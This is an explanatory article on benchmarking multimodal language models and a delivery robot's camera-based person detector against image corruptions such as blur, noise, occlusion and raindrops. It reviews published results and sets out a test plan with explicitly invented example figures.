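*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of synthetic and real motion blur, a global corruption. The researchers blurred 4,913 sharp photographs and used a trained network to compute features for these, the sharp originals and photographs with real blur. The distance from the features of the really blurred photographs was 22.9 for the sharp photographs and 15.9 for the synthetically blurred ones. Synthetic blur therefore removed only about 31%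 of the distance, though the researchers call it a faithful approximation. They compared only the images' features, not how well models answered questions about the images.

### Models that answer questions about images

Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, MLLM-IC, covers 40 corruption types and 34 skills. It groups corruptions as global, regional or pixel-level by how the operation works rather than by how much of the image it changes. Noise counts as pixel-level, while JPEG compression and weather count as regional, although they usually alter the whole image. A score for the regional group therefore doesn't measure performance on local corruptions.

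The individual corruption types are more useful. These are accuracies on a smaller version of the benchmark with 50 questions per skill:

| Images | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.5% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | 63.0% | 75.5% | 74.6% | 61.5% |
| Noise | 63.9% | 66.9% | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| Compression | 58.6% | 65.7% | 67.4% | 56.2% |
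| Blur | 53.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 55.1% |

Occlusion, which blacks out regions, was milder on average than noise or blur. The corruptions weren't matched in strength, so this doesn't show that local corruptions are milder in general. Comparing models is safer, because all of them were tested on the same corruptions. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points with occlusion and 6.6 with noise, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 3.2 and 11.8. An operator who expects dirt on the lens would therefore weigh these models differently from one who expects sensor noise.

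*VLM-RobustBench*, whose glass blur was most harmful at its lowest level, also tests how much the models need the image. If a model scores a on clean images, b on corrupted ones and c with no image, the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes is

(a − b) / (a − c)

*VLM-RobustBench* reports that having the image raises accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a set of questions about visible content. On MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, the image adds only 11.9 points, and the models keep about two-thirds of their accuracy without it. A small drop in accuracy on MMMU-Pro when images are corrupted may therefore mean that the questions hardly depend on the image.

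The benchmark uses one fixed draw for each image and level. This makes the results repeatable, but unexpected ones can still reflect sampling variance rather than the models' true behaviour, contrary to the benchmark paper's argument. For example, the paper reports that corruptions improved Qwen3-VL-4B's results on MMMU-Pro by an average of about half a point on 532 questions, but the clean score alone has a standard error of two points. All 133 comparisons use that same clean score, so if it was low by chance, every corruption would look less harmful.

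A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, from 2026, covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini. It again finds that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models, and that resampling and geometric distortion cause the largest losses. The suite includes three kinds of occluding mask, but the main analysis groups corruptions by type and severity, and doesn't compare local with global ones.

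The choice of questions can also hide differences between models. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* that existing test sets contain too many questions that fail to distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model recognises that it can't see well. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence in each answer. They grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

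ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, its calibration error is 30 points. As corruption increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, especially on hard questions. The experiment had only 36 easy and 29 hard questions, so one answer changes accuracy in either group by about three points. Refusals didn't count as right or wrong, so a model could improve its score by declining to answer about badly damaged images. Declining may be good behaviour, but a report should give the refusal rate. All three corruptions (Gaussian noise, defocus and JPEG compression) were global, so the study doesn't show whether models are also overconfident when something hides part of the image.

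### Why one question fails and another survives

In one example, Borszukovszki and colleagues asked GPT-4V what was on a sheep. It correctly answered that there was a tag on the sheep's ear, but with level-2 noise it answered that there was nothing unusual. It gave 95% confidence both times. The answer depends on a few pixels, whereas the model could use the sheep's whole body to identify the kind of animal.

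The effect of a local corruption depends on whether it hits the pixels needed to answer the question. Suppose the tag is 10 × 10 pixels and lies well inside a 224 × 224 image. A randomly placed 56 × 56 square covers 6% of the image. It hides the whole tag in about 8% of draws, or (47/169)², and misses it entirely in 85%. If the sheep is 150 × 100 pixels, the same square can hide at most about a fifth of it. A blur across the whole image that is strong enough to erase the tag would make the question about the tag unanswerable in every draw, but might not affect the question about the sheep.

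If the model fails only when the square hides the whole tag, its average accuracy on the tag question falls by just 8 points. A tester can mark the region that contains the evidence for each question and group the answers by how much of that region the mask hides, as with masks that cover part of an object. Some questions, such as how many people are in a crowd, need evidence from several regions. Others can be answered without the image, so the tester should also ask each question with no image. *R-Bench* (2024) compares answers about clean and distorted versions of the same image, so it shows which answers the distortion changed.

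### A test plan for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot uses one 1280 × 720 camera to decide whether a person is in its path. The operator collects 600 frames with a person in the path and 600 without, each from a different encounter. The main measure is missed people. The second is false stops, because a robot that always stopped would miss nobody.

The tester corrupts the full-size frames, then resizes them as the robot does. Level 3 represents a bad day in the robot's logs. Level 5 is the strongest setting at which a small panel can still spot nearly everyone. The settings might be:

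| Fault | Kind | Levels 1 to 5 | Versions per frame and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | Global, deterministic | Gaussian blur of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels | 1 |
| Compression | Global, deterministic | JPEG quality 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5 | 1 |
| Low light with noise | Global, stochastic | 60%, 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% of normal brightness | 4 draws |
| Raindrops | Local, stochastic | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% coverage | 4 draws |
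| Glare | Local, stochastic | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% coverage | 4 draws |
| Scratches | Local, fixed for each camera | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% coverage | 10 simulated cameras |
| Condensation | Local, then global | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% coverage | 4 growth patterns |

That makes 28 versions of each frame at each level, or 168,000 classifications. At 20 frames a second, the test takes about two hours and 20 minutes. Condensation has the same strength at all five levels, so its results also show how the miss rate changes with coverage alone.

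Before the test, the operator sets limits for level 3: the robot may miss at most 10% of people and make false stops in at most 5% of empty frames. These invented results show how the table might look:

| Fault at level 3 | Coverage | PSNR | LPIPS | People missed | Differences between versions | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 3.0% | – | 2.0% |
| Defocus | 100% | 25 dB | 0.35 | 6.0% | – | 2.5% |
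| Compression | 100% | 30 dB | 0.20 | 4.0% | – | 2.0% |
| Low light with noise | 100% | 9 dB | 0.45 | 8.0% | 11% missed at least once in 4 draws | 3.0% |
| Raindrops | 10% | 24 dB | 0.15 | 7.0% | 19% missed at least once in 4 draws | 6.0% |
| Glare | 10% | 18 dB | 0.15 | 9.0% | 27% missed at least once in 4 draws | 4.0% |
| Scratches | 2% | 30 dB | 0.05 | 4.5% | Worst camera missed 9% | 2.5% |
| Condensation | 50% | 20 dB | 0.30 | 12.0% | 20% missed at least once in 4 patterns | 4.5% |

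The robot misses too many people when the fault is condensation and makes too many false stops when it is raindrops. It misses 7.2% of people on average across the seven faults, and that average would have passed. The result for glare is too close to the limit to be a clear pass, because sampling error could be as much as 2.3 points either way.

The robot misses people at similar rates in low light and glare, but it misses mostly the same people in every low-light draw and different people as the glare moves. A second camera at another angle might therefore help with glare, while low light probably calls for a better sensor or a lamp. At one camera position, a scratch makes the robot miss twice as many people as usual, which can't be seen from the average for scratches. The tester should look at where that scratch lies and try similar scratches.

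The plan should also include tests with real faults. The operator could mount two cameras side by side, spray water on one lens, and record 200 new encounters. If the robot misses far more people through the wet lens than with synthetic drops of similar coverage, the synthetic drops are too mild or look wrong.

### What a reviewer should look for

Results for each kind of corruption should come before any average, because a few corruptions can dominate the average. Oei and colleagues measured how far nine models' estimates of optical flow, the motion of each pixel between frames, shifted when the video was corrupted. FlowNet2 had the second-largest average shift, at 7.0 pixels, but rain and snow accounted for 74% of its total over 20 corruptions. Its median shift was the third-smallest, and under Gaussian noise its estimates shifted the least of the nine. A warehouse operator who looked only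 at the average might reject a suitable model because of weather that would never occur indoors.

A reviewer should be able to find:

- the real fault that each corruption represents, and whether it is local or global and stochastic or deterministic
- the measured coverage at each level, with its range if the masks are random
- a second measure of strength, such as PSNR or LPIPS
- the number of draws, and whether each image, journey or camera had its own
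- clean results, then results for each kind and level with error bars, before any overall average
- a comparison with real faults, or a statement that there wasn't one
- for models that answer questions, the score without images, the refusal rate and the share of the evidence hidden
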